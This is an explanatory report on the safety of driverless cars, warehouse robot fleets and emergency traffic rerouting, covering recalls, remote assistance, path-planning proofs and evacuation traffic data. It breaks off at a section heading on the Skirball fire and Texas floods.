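# Safety and assurance of AI that moves vehicles and goods: driverless cars, warehouse robots and emergency rerouting

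## What AI controls in transport and warehouses

Artificial intelligence now drives taxis, and a smaller number of trucks, without a human driver. It also controls fleets of robots that carry goods around warehouses, and it chooses routes for drivers using phone navigation and for ambulances and fire engines. The driverless taxis and trucks use an automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without anyone in the vehicle having to be ready to take over. Driver assistance, found in most new cars, still requires a person to watch the road.

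A mistake can enter these systems at several points, and the right repair depends on where it entered. The easiest way to see these points is to follow a single decision through each system.

### A driverless car meets a closed road

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a driverless car as several layers of software that work in sequence. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects. For a driverless taxi approaching a freeway ramp that a road crew has closed for the night, the list would include cones, a sign and perhaps a parked truck. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go next. Planning computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

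Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has merged some of these layers. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together and which Waymo has tuned on driving data. The slower model is for scenes where a physically clear path may not be the right one to take. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes may be clear. A system looking only for free space would drive on, but the slower model can prompt the car to turn round or go another way. A closed ramp is a milder case, because the gap between two cones is often wide enough for a car. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path.

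A separate program then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this check as a safeguard for a driving model whose inner workings are hard to follow. Engineers would call this a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches a system in use and triggers a fallback when the system is about to cross a limit.

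The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo treats as one more input, something like memory. The map helps in poor visibility, but it may be wrong on the night of a closure, because it shows the ramp as open until an update arrives. The fleet manager, the software that assigns jobs and routes to many vehicles at once, can route the taxi another way if the road authority or another car has reported the closure to it. If the taxi is already at the cones and its software cannot choose a path, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a way round.

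In April 2026 this chain failed repeatedly in Phoenix. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's account of one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo later filed a recall, which is a formal report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, of a safety defect and its remedy. For driverless cars the remedy is usually a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Better sensing might fix the first fault, which is one of perception, but not the second, in which the car recognises the zone and ranks another hazard above it.

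### A warehouse robot fetches a shelf

Warehouse robots work in a much simpler environment. In the common design, which Amazon acquired when it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, the goods sit on free-standing shelves and low, flat robots bring whole shelves to the workers.

When a customer orders a toothbrush, the fleet management software picks a robot, a packing station and a shelf that holds the toothbrush, then plans a route between them. It treats the floor as a grid and reserves squares ahead of each robot so that no two robots use the same square at once. The robot reads markers on the floor to track its position. It slides under the shelf, lifts it, joins the queue at the station and waits while a worker takes the toothbrush. Then it carries the shelf back, often to a different spot. If a box has fallen into the aisle, a sensor on the robot makes it stop, and the software has to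 close the blocked squares and send the other robots around them.

In warehouses, central software makes most of the decisions, whereas a driverless taxi makes most of its decisions on board and can still steer if it loses its connection. A shelf robot that loses contact with its fleet-management software can do little except stand still. Operators keep people out of most of the robot floor, so the typical difficulty is congestion, because hundreds of robots have to use the same few squares. Workers meet the robots at the packing stations and when something breaks.

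### A routing service sends traffic round an incident

A routing service chooses a route but does not drive the vehicle. It stores the road network as a set of links, each with an expected travel time, and searches for the route with the smallest total. The travel times come from past traffic and the current positions of phones on the road. When a crash blocks a main road, the service detects it from phones slowing down there or from a report by a driver or the police. It then raises the travel time on that link, and the search returns a different route.

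Drivers still steer, but if enough of them follow the same advice from a navigation service, the service is in effect moving the traffic. In a hypothetical case, the main road normally takes 10 minutes and now takes 25, while a side street takes 14. If the service sends everyone to the side street, that route soon takes 30. A good service has to predict the effect of its own advice, which it can measure only after a delay. Emergencies add a harder problem, since speed data alone cannot show whether a road is empty because it is quiet or because a fire is approaching it.

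### Limits, fallbacks and the people who can step in

Operators limit driverless cars to the roads, speeds, weather and times in which they have approval to run, which engineers call the "operational design domain". These limits can be tightened overnight. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Operators also tighten limits as a temporary fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers a May 2026 recall of cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and lists stricter weather limits and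 updated maps as the interim remedy. These measures make a car less likely to reach a flooded lane but don't improve how it handles one.

When a system cannot go on, it falls back to a safe stop, usually stationary with the hazard lights on, which standards call a "minimal risk condition". The reasoning is that a stationary vehicle is unlikely to hit anything, but Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumes everybody else can adapt to it. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as designed and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

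Remote help comes in two forms that news reports often confuse. In remote assistance, a person answers the vehicle's questions or suggests a path, but the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a network. Waymo says it offers only assistance. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not watch the cars continuously, a car initiates each request, and the software may reject the answer. However, The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that one US-based team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

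Delay is one reason the difference matters. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 65 miles an hour travels roughly four metres in the shorter time and seven in the longer, and a steering command would take more time to travel back. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice about some cones.

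Human override is a broad term for any means by which a person can stop or redirect an automated vehicle or robot, or keep it out of an area, whether on the spot or from a distance. Examples include a police officer getting into a stalled driverless taxi to move it and a regulator barring a whole fleet from freeways.

Crises are hard on these systems partly because of distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes incoming data unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested a model. A witness at a California Assembly hearing in 2024 described driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Tandon and colleagues classify this as a failure of perception and argue that the training data contains few examples of such rare scenes. That seems the most likely explanation, though the hearing did not establish what the software detected.

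In a common-cause failure, one fault or outside event disables many units at the same time. In August 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes on the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. Ten unrelated breakdowns at once would be very unlikely, and Cruise, the operator, blamed an overloaded mobile network. Whole fleets have since come to a halt in San Francisco and Wuhan.

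Common causes also undermine remote assistance. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work well while requests arrive independently, but it works badly when a single event sets off hundreds of them within minutes.

### How many there are

Waymo's fleet has grown by half since then. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000 cars in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. By late November, two recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company operates in 15 US cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about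 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles it drives in California carry no passenger, which matters when interpreting crash rates per mile. Waymo also has competitors. In February, Senator Markey's office wrote to seven major US operators, including Tesla, Zoox and the truck operator Aurora, about their remote staff.

China's fleets are of similar size, though harder to count. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) puts WeRide's fleet at more than 1,800 at the end of July, spread over 13 countries. Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese operator, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Distance is a better guide to Apollo Go's scale than fleet size. 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) reports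 about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo was already driving more than four million miles a week in February. The two companies may count distance differently, because "autonomous" distance can include cars with a safety driver on board.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Pony.ai has put a fully driverless light truck into production and has begun deploying it with logistics customers in China's biggest cities.

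Warehouse robots far outnumber all of these. Amazon announced its millionth in July 2025, or more than 200 robots for every car Waymo has today.

### Three harms

Injury is the harm people think of first. In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car then struck her and dragged her beneath it.

A driverless car can cause an obstruction without hitting anything. Early in 2026, one stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance heading to the scene until emergency workers moved the car themselves. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. Tandon and colleagues do not claim that the delay changed any patient's outcome, and it would be very hard to show whether it did. In 2023, San Francisco's transport agency complained about a more mundane problem, robotaxis repeatedly making unplanned stops in front of buses and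 trams.

Loss of service harms people and businesses that have come to depend on the system, such as a blind passenger whose usual taxi no longer runs or a pharmacy whose supplier's warehouse has stopped. This harm gets the least attention, perhaps because switching a system off looks cautious.

Measures that reduce one harm often increase another. A safe stop lowers the risk of injury but can block a road. Keeping driverless cars off freeways protects road crews but takes a service away from passengers. A low count of one harm is also weak evidence about the others. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026, so they would not appear in a table of crashes, but California still judged the danger to construction workers serious enough for a ban.

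Covering all of this takes several kinds of evidence. An engineer can use a mathematical model to work out what must happen if certain assumptions hold, such as whether robots on a given floor can lock each other in place. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a reviewer can check whether its reasoning is coherent. Simulations and track tests show how the system behaves in situations somebody thought to try, and experiments on people show how quickly and how well a remote operator can step in. Crash and injury statistics show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, provided they cover enough miles or hours. Recall filings give the manufacturer's own account of what went wrong and how it responded. Case reports and official incident records can establish that a failure is possible and how it unfolded, including the obstructions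 that crash statistics miss, but seldom how common it is.

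## Mathematical models of robot fleets: collisions, deadlocks and delays

To prove results about a fleet of warehouse robots, researchers model the floor as a graph, a set of cells (vertices) with links between neighbouring cells (edges). Time advances in equal steps. Each robot has a start cell and a goal cell, and at each step it either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Multi-agent path finding is the problem of choosing a path for every robot so that none collide.

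*Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) rules out two kinds of collision. In a vertex conflict, two robots are in the same cell at the same step. In an edge conflict, two robots in neighbouring cells swap places, so they would meet head-on halfway. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which collects the definitions in use, calls this second kind a "swapping" conflict. The usual aim is to find the conflict-free plan with the smallest total travel time, which is the sum of all the robots' arrival times.

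Reducing that total can make the last robot arrive later. Yu and LaValle give an example with three robots that must all go the same way round a loop. If the longest stretch of the loop is 20 steps, going clockwise gives a total of 43 steps, and the last robot arrives at step 21. Going anticlockwise cuts the total to 32, but the last robot arrives at step 24.

### Two robots in a corridor

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A corridor one robot wide has cells numbered 1 to 5 from west to east and a small bay beside cell 4. A robot called Red starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Another, Blue, starts in the bay and has to reach cell 1. Red must go first, because the bay is the only place where the two can pass. In the best plan, Blue waits in the bay until Red moves out of cell 4. Red arrives at step 4 and Blue at step 7, so their arrival times add up to 11 steps.

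That plan is easy to find by hand, but the general problem is NP-hard. A fast method that always found the best plan would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Yu and LaValle prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a robot floor. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the solver must set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one condition met. Each variable becomes a pair of parallel aisles, one for true and one for false, and a robot must drive through one of them. Each clause becomes a robot that must come the other way, through an aisle matching one of its three conditions. All the robots can reach their goals without pausing exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With n variables and m clauses, they then take a total of (n + m)(m + 2)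 steps, or 35 in the paper's example with four variables and three clauses.

The difficulty therefore comes from robots using the same aisles in opposite directions, as Red and Blue do. Yu (2015) shows in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* that the problem is just as hard on flat layouts, where no aisle crosses over another. He suggests changing the building to keep opposing traffic apart, with highways or raised crossings. Finding a workable plan is far easier than finding the best one. This is good for safety, because a suboptimal plan delays parcels but need not make robots collide.

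### What large fleets use instead

Most of industry doesn't solve the joint problem, according to Varambally, Li and Koenig in *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* (2022). Instead, each robot plans its own shortest path and avoids the others by reserving cells, usually first come, first served. Reservations prevent collisions even when a robot breaks down, but they don't by themselves prevent deadlock, in which robots wait for each other forever. In the corridor, Blue would find cell 4 free at the start, reserve it, drive out and soon be stuck facing Red. Operators therefore also need traffic rules such as one-way aisles. Varambally and colleagues add that congestion grows as the floor fills up.

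Conflict-based search plans jointly only where robots' paths conflict. It first finds each robot's best path as if the others weren't there, which would put Red and Blue both in cell 3 at step 2. The search then splits into two branches, one that bars Red from cell 3 at that step and one that bars Blue, and replans the barred robot in each. It continues from whichever branch looks most promising until no conflicts remain. Finding the best plan limits the basic version to a few hundred robots within a minute. Versions such as the one in *EECBS* (2020) accept a plan within a fixed factor of the best and can handle about a thousand.

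Planning by fixed priority is quicker still. The robots plan one after another, and each avoids the paths already planned. This works if Red plans first, but if Blue plans first, Blue drives straight to cell 1 and leaves Red no path, even though a good plan exists. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) points out this weakness, and Varambally and colleagues get round it by retrying with a new random order. In their simulation with 50 robots, this took about 3 seconds per plan, compared with about 12 for a form of conflict-based search, when both methods modelled turning and looked 12 steps ahead.

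Priorities can also change from step to step. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) summarises a method called priority inheritance with backtracking, in which the robot with higher priority gets a contested cell and pushes the other one aside. The pushed robot inherits the higher priority, so it can push others in turn. A robot that reaches its goal drops to the lowest priority, so every robot eventually gets the highest priority and reaches its goal. But *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) makes this guarantee conditional on the layout. The guarantee holds, for example, if removing any single cell leaves the rest of the floor connected. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because removing cell 3 cuts it in two.

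Real warehouses also keep issuing new goals, so plans need regular updating. The method in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) replans every few steps and resolves only the conflicts within a short window ahead. The window must be at least as long as the gap between replans, or robots could collide before the next one. The method handled up to 1,000 simulated robots, enough to fill 38.9% of the empty cells. However, a short window gives a weaker guarantee of progress than of avoiding collisions. If the planner looked only one step ahead, it would send both Red and Blue into the corridor, and Blue would have to back out again.

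### One robot falls behind

So far every robot has kept perfect time. Now suppose Red's wheels slip in cell 2, while Blue goes on following the clock.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, as planned | bay | bay | bay | bay | 4 | 3 |
| Red, as planned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Red, one step late | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Red, two steps late | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

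If Red is one step late, the robots collide in cell 4 at step 4. If Red is two steps late, they meet head-on as they try to swap cells 3 and 4 between steps 4 and 5. Working bumpers or sensors would prevent the crash but leave the robots deadlocked, with Red waiting for cell 4 and Blue for cell 3, until somebody makes a new plan.

One remedy is to add slack to the plan. If Blue leaves the bay one step later, the total rises from 11 to 12 and the plan can absorb a delay of one step. Researchers call such a plan 1-robust. A delay of two steps still causes a collision, and no fixed amount of slack covers every delay. Another remedy is to make all the robots finish each step before any starts the next. This is safe, but the whole fleet moves at the pace of its slowest robot.

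### Fixing the order instead of the time

In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) keep the order of moves in the plan but discard its timetable. They turn the plan into an action dependency graph, whose vertices are moves rather than cells. An arrow from one move to another means that the second can't start until the first is complete. Arrows link each robot's own moves in order. An arrow also runs from the move in which one robot leaves a cell to the move in which another robot later enters it.

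The corridor needs four arrows between robots:

- Red's move from 4 to 5 comes before Blue's move from the bay to 4.
- Red's move from 3 to 4 comes before Blue's move from 4 to 3.
- Red's move from 2 to 3 comes before Blue's move from 3 to 2.
- Red's move from 1 to 2 comes before Blue's move from 2 to 1.

Only the first arrow is needed here, because once Red has reached cell 5 the other three conditions already hold. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) notes that these graphs contain many such redundant arrows, which waste memory and radio messages.

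Each robot reports every move it completes. The fleet manager adds a move to a robot's command queue only when the other robots have finished everything that move depends on. If Red is delayed in cell 2 for a minute, Blue has to wait an extra minute in the bay. This increases the total travel time, but the robots can't collide, because Blue never gets the command to enter a cell before Red has completely left it.

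If the graph has no cycles, the robots also cannot deadlock. While any moves remain unfinished, we can start at one of them, step back along an arrow to an unfinished move it is waiting for, and repeat. Because there are finitely many moves and no cycles, we must eventually reach a move that isn't waiting for anything. That move can go ahead. When it finishes, the same argument applies to the remaining moves, until every robot has arrived.

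This argument fails if the graph contains a cycle. Hönig and colleagues give the example of four robots filling a two-by-two square, each moving into the next one's cell. No two share a cell or swap places, so an ordinary planner accepts the plan. But each robot has to wait for the next one to leave, so none can start. The rotation works only if all four move in perfect unison, which real robots can't do. Software can find such a cycle in the graph before anything moves, or the planner can avoid creating one. *CREST* (2026), which deals with rearranging warehouse shelves, avoids cycles by using the slack described earlier. In a 1-robust plan, every arrow points from an earlier step to a later one, so the arrows can't form a cycle.

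Hönig and colleagues tested the method in an Amazon simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 packing stations, and recorded no collisions. Over 500 seconds the stations were busy 24% of the time, compared with 9% when the robots moved in lockstep. They also ran six physical robots alongside six virtual ones for several minutes, slowed one down and put a virtual obstacle in the way, again without a collision. These tests were small, and the proof is stronger evidence that the method prevents collisions between robots.

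However, Varambally and colleagues found that when the software switched from an old plan to a new one, it could assign two robots the same starting cell, which is a collision before the new plan has begun. They added a check for this. The argument about cycles was correct, but it did not cover how two plans are joined.

A fixed order can also cause delays. If the robot that is supposed to go first is stuck at the far end of the building, everything behind it waits unnecessarily. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) introduced a graph in which some arrows can switch direction while the robots are driving. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) chooses the switches by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem with constraints that prevent deadlock.

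### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that each robot knows where it is, stays close to its path, eventually finishes each move, and promptly reports when it has. Hönig and colleagues also assume a layout in which parked robots never block the others. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real warehouse, and the consequences differ a lot depending on which one does.

Wrong position reports are the most dangerous errors. If Red misreads a floor marker and reports that it has reached cell 5 while it is still in cell 4, the fleet manager releases Blue and the two collide. The dependency graph relies on these reports, so it cannot protect against a false one. A box that has fallen off a shelf poses a similar problem, because the software has no record of it. In both cases, the remaining protection is a sensor on the robot, acting as a runtime monitor.

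The model doesn't include people. A worker who steps into an aisle is treated as an unexpected obstacle. In the design by Hönig and colleagues, a robot that detects one stops by itself, clears its command queue and asks for a new plan, which took 15 seconds on average in their simulation. Tests and injury records are needed to show whether the robot detects the person soon enough and can brake in time with a loaded shelf on its back. Amazon says its Hercules robots can lift 1,250 pounds. It describes another robot, Proteus, as able to move safely among employees in open areas. Any evidence for that claim would have to concern Proteus's sensors and brakes, since a proof about robots taking turns in a corridor doesn't cover people.

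Losing the radio connection mostly causes delays. If Red's report never arrives, Blue stays where it is. But a robot will still carry out any moves left in its command queue before it stops, and there may be several. These moves don't endanger other robots, because the fleet manager has already cleared them, but they might endanger a person, because a stop command sent by radio wouldn't get through. A human override for such a fleet therefore needs at least one way to stop a robot without the network, such as a button on the robot or a switch that cuts its power.

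When a robot breaks down, the guarantee still rules out collisions but no longer ensures that every robot finishes its job. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that the guarantee holds for any delay "as long as the delay is finite". If Red breaks down in cell 2, Blue still won't hit it, but Blue will wait in the bay forever unless someone removes Red or the planner gives Blue a different job. In a busy warehouse, other robots may be waiting for Blue, and others for them, so one dead robot can stop a large part of the floor even though every rule has been followed.

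### DeepFleet learns to predict traffic

Amazon's DeepFleet instead learns how robot traffic behaves from records of robots' positions, goals and movements in Amazon warehouses. Agaskar, Siva and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepFleet* as a group of four neural networks. Amazon wrote the robots' software, but it says that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the time available for planning.

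The four designs differ mainly in how much of the floor each robot's forecast draws on. The researchers tested them on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds, using its own earlier predictions as input.

| Design | What it works from | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
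| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest robots, cells and objects | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot plus the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as an image, one pixel per cell | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as linked cells over time | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

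Congestion here is the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If the true share were 20%, an error of 3.4% would put the forecast at about 19.3% or 20.7%. The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at timing when robots load and unload. In the image-floor model's forecasts, robots jumped across the floor from one second to the next. The models differed greatly in size and training data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the smallest model came close to the best and the largest did worst, which suggests that a robot's immediate surroundings matter more than a view of the whole floor.

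The 3.4% result is impressive for a forecast of queues, but the test provides almost no evidence about collisions. The position error is the average distance between the predicted and true paths after the software has shifted them in time to match as closely as possible. This measure doesn't penalise timing errors, which matter because a collision requires two robots to be in the same place at the same moment. The forecasts also can't contain the collisions that a safety engineer would want to count. In the robot-centric model, a fixed rule outside the network makes a robot wait whenever another has reserved the cell it wants. In the graph-floor model, the move with the higher confidence goes ahead and the other robot returns to its previous position.

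*DeepFleet* also gives no separate error rates for disruptions such as a network outage or the closure of half the aisles. Its robot-centric model learns to copy what robots did in the past, so these conditions would be a distribution shift.

Amazon claims that DeepFleet makes its robot fleet 10% more efficient. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, writes that DeepFleet can already help assign jobs and steer robots around congestion, but concedes that "we still have a lot to figure out". The DeepFleet paper measures only forecasts and doesn't report a trial in a working warehouse, so Amazon's statement is the only evidence for the 10% figure.

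### Learned planners with a fallback

Other researchers do let learned software choose the moves, usually alongside a conventional algorithm. *PRIMAL3* (2026) combines a learned planner with LaCAM3, an established search method. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) builds its planner around a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen, but still passes the planner's output to an action dependency graph. This seems sensible, because a poor prediction then delays the robots while the graph's rules still keep them apart.

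*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (October 2026) gives the clearest recent guarantee, a proof that an algorithm called CGAR completes every goal that nobody withdraws or replaces. Each new goal gets a numbered ticket, so among n robots at most n − 1 older goals can be ahead of it. When a goal becomes the oldest, it has a fixed number of seconds to finish. If it misses that deadline, the algorithm suspends normal routing and completes the goal with a fallback procedure. Each older goal therefore ends in finite time, and so does the new one.

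A finite delay can still be long. With 100 robots and a deadline of 60 seconds, the last goal in line could take 100 minutes even if the fallback were never used. Typical performance needs testing, and the paper reports such tests for another of its algorithms, PLATM. On a new layout of the same size and density, the number of tasks PLATM completed was within 3.9% of the number on the original layout, but only after recalibration for the new map. Closing some aisles after a spill or a small fire also creates a new map in effect, so an operator would want to know how well the algorithm works before it is recalibrated.

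## Rerouting traffic in an emergency: network models and evacuation records

No software plans for all the drivers in a city the way fleet management software can plan for all the robots in a warehouse. A navigation app looks for the fastest route for one car at a time. This can leave every driver worse off even with perfect data, and the data are far from perfect in a fire or flood.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

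Easley and Kleinberg use a standard example in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012), in which 4,000 cars have to get from a city centre to a suburb by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a bridge, which takes one minute to cross for every 100 cars on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with a similar wide road and ends with a similar bridge. The cars split evenly, so each bridge takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65.

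Now the city opens a link from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one, so short that driving it takes no time. The first driver to try it crosses both bridges, skips both wide roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, because a bridge takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road always takes 45. Everyone ends up crossing both bridges, and every trip takes 80 minutes.

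No driver can save time by switching back to an old route alone. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* calculates that a driver who did so would need 85 minutes. Yet if the city closed the link, every driver would save 15 minutes. Traffic researchers call this Braess's paradox, after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968.

A planner who controlled every car would limit traffic on the link rather than close it. The best plan sends 500 cars over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Each bridge then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes to cross. The 500 arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, for an average of 64.7. But any of the 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by joining the 500, so the plan fails if drivers are free to choose. To carry it out, a navigation company would have to hide the fastest route from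 most of its customers.

### How bad selfish routing can get

Researchers call it selfish routing when each driver takes their own quickest route. They measure the loss by dividing the total travel time by the lowest total a planner could achieve. In the example, that is 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24.

If the delay on every link is linear, meaning a fixed time plus a fixed amount per car, the ratio cannot exceed 4/3. Two parallel roads are enough to reach this limit. Suppose one always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. A planner would send half the cars down each road, for an average of 45 minutes.

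To prove this, suppose a link takes ax + b minutes with x cars on it. Let x be the number of cars under selfish routing and y the number under the best plan.

- Freeze all travel times at their selfish values. Every driver is already on a fastest route at those times, so moving everyone to the best plan's routes can't lower the total. Added up over all links, x(ax + b) is therefore at most y(ax + b).
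- The best plan's true total is the sum of y(ay + b). The frozen times change this by ay(x − y) on each link.
- Whatever y is, y(x − y) is at most x²/4. The frozen times therefore add at most a quarter of the selfish total.

So the selfish total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the selfish total, which means it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

On real roads close to capacity, each extra car adds far more delay than the one before, so delay does not rise linearly with traffic. If delays rise steeply enough, the ratio of selfish drivers' total travel time to the total under a perfect plan has no upper limit. There is still a weaker guarantee that selfish drivers never spend more time in total than twice as many cars would under a perfect plan.

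Heavier traffic doesn't always increase the loss from selfish routing. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) varies the number of trips in a model of Sioux Falls, a standard test network. Up to about 37,000 trips an hour the ratio is exactly 1, so a planner could not improve on the drivers' own choices. It then rises above 1, and falls back towards 1 as traffic becomes very heavy. One explanation is that once every route is full, a planner has no spare road to use. The paper also constructs a three-link network in which selfish routing is always inefficient, so the pattern isn't universal. The model assumes steady flows and leaves out queues that back up and block junctions. Still, it suggests that clever routing would help most early in an evacuation, before all the exits fill up.

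### Coordinated routing on ordinary days

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google tested coordinated routing in 10 major US cities. Google chose roughly 100 congested road segments in each city. On some days Google Maps worked as usual, and on others it steered drivers away from those segments if another route took about as long. Google applied each day's setting to a whole city instead of to randomly chosen trips, which makes sense because diverting one car changes the traffic for others.

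The change affected fewer than 2% of trips. Driving speeds rose by a median of about 2% on the chosen segments. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. A 2016 study estimated that congestion could fall by as much as 30% if some drivers accepted slightly slower routes (The Register, 2016). The two studies measured different things, but the live experiment is the better guide to what a company can achieve without asking much of its users.

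Navigation apps can also save time outside emergencies. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that users of the app saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, while those it sent off their usual route saved 12.5%. The researchers worked for Google and used traffic data from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter.

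Such advice looks less useful when many drivers follow it. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) simulates cities where the share of drivers following it ranges from none to all. The services' routes were 68–97% alike, so using several competing apps doesn't spread the traffic much. The paper also describes Leonia, a small New Jersey town whose narrow streets filled up in 2017 after apps repeatedly sent drivers through it to avoid a congested highway.

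Google's result is weak evidence about evacuations because the company diverted drivers only where a second route was about as quick. A canyon with two exits may not have such a route.

### How a burning street becomes the fastest route

In a fire, a routing service that looks for the quickest route can direct drivers toward the fire. Suppose the main road out of a suburb takes 25 minutes because of heavy traffic, while a hillside street normally takes 12. The fire reaches the hillside, but its residents have left, so the service detects no slow-moving phones there. It relies instead on past speeds, or on those of the last few cars to get through, and recommends the hillside street because both make it look clear.

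Police close the street at 2:05, but the map doesn't change until 2:20 because one person has to report the closure and another has to check it. By then, a driver who asked for directions at 2:10 has already reached the barrier, or the fire if the police haven't put up a barrier yet.

Forecasts add another error. A service may predict what traffic will be like when the driver gets to each road, but it learns this mostly from ordinary days, so an evacuation is a distribution shift. The Palisades fire in Los Angeles shows how large the shift can be. Researchers at the University of Maryland used INRIX data to compare vehicle movements on 7 January 2025, when the fire started, with those on a normal day, 3 December 2024. According to INRIX's account of the study, *Learning from the Palisades Fire*, 59% more vehicles than normal left the area between noon and 1 pm, and 43% of departing vehicles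 tried to leave by Sunset Boulevard, compared with 26% on a typical day. Together, the two changes raised traffic on Sunset by an estimated 159%.

A forecast based on the normal day would therefore have missed more than 60% of the cars on Sunset, because both the amount of traffic and people's choice of road had changed. A forecast that had the right number of departures but assumed drivers would take their usual roads would still have missed nearly 40%.

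If a navigation service gives a thousand drivers the same advice, they may be stuck on a narrow hillside street before it detects the jam. A software fault can have a similar effect without any disaster. This is a common-cause failure, since one fault misdirects many vehicles that are all working properly. deCourville reports in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (2026) that a Google Maps glitch sent drivers in Scotland off course in September 2026 and caused days of major traffic problems.

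### From the Skirball fire to the Texas floods

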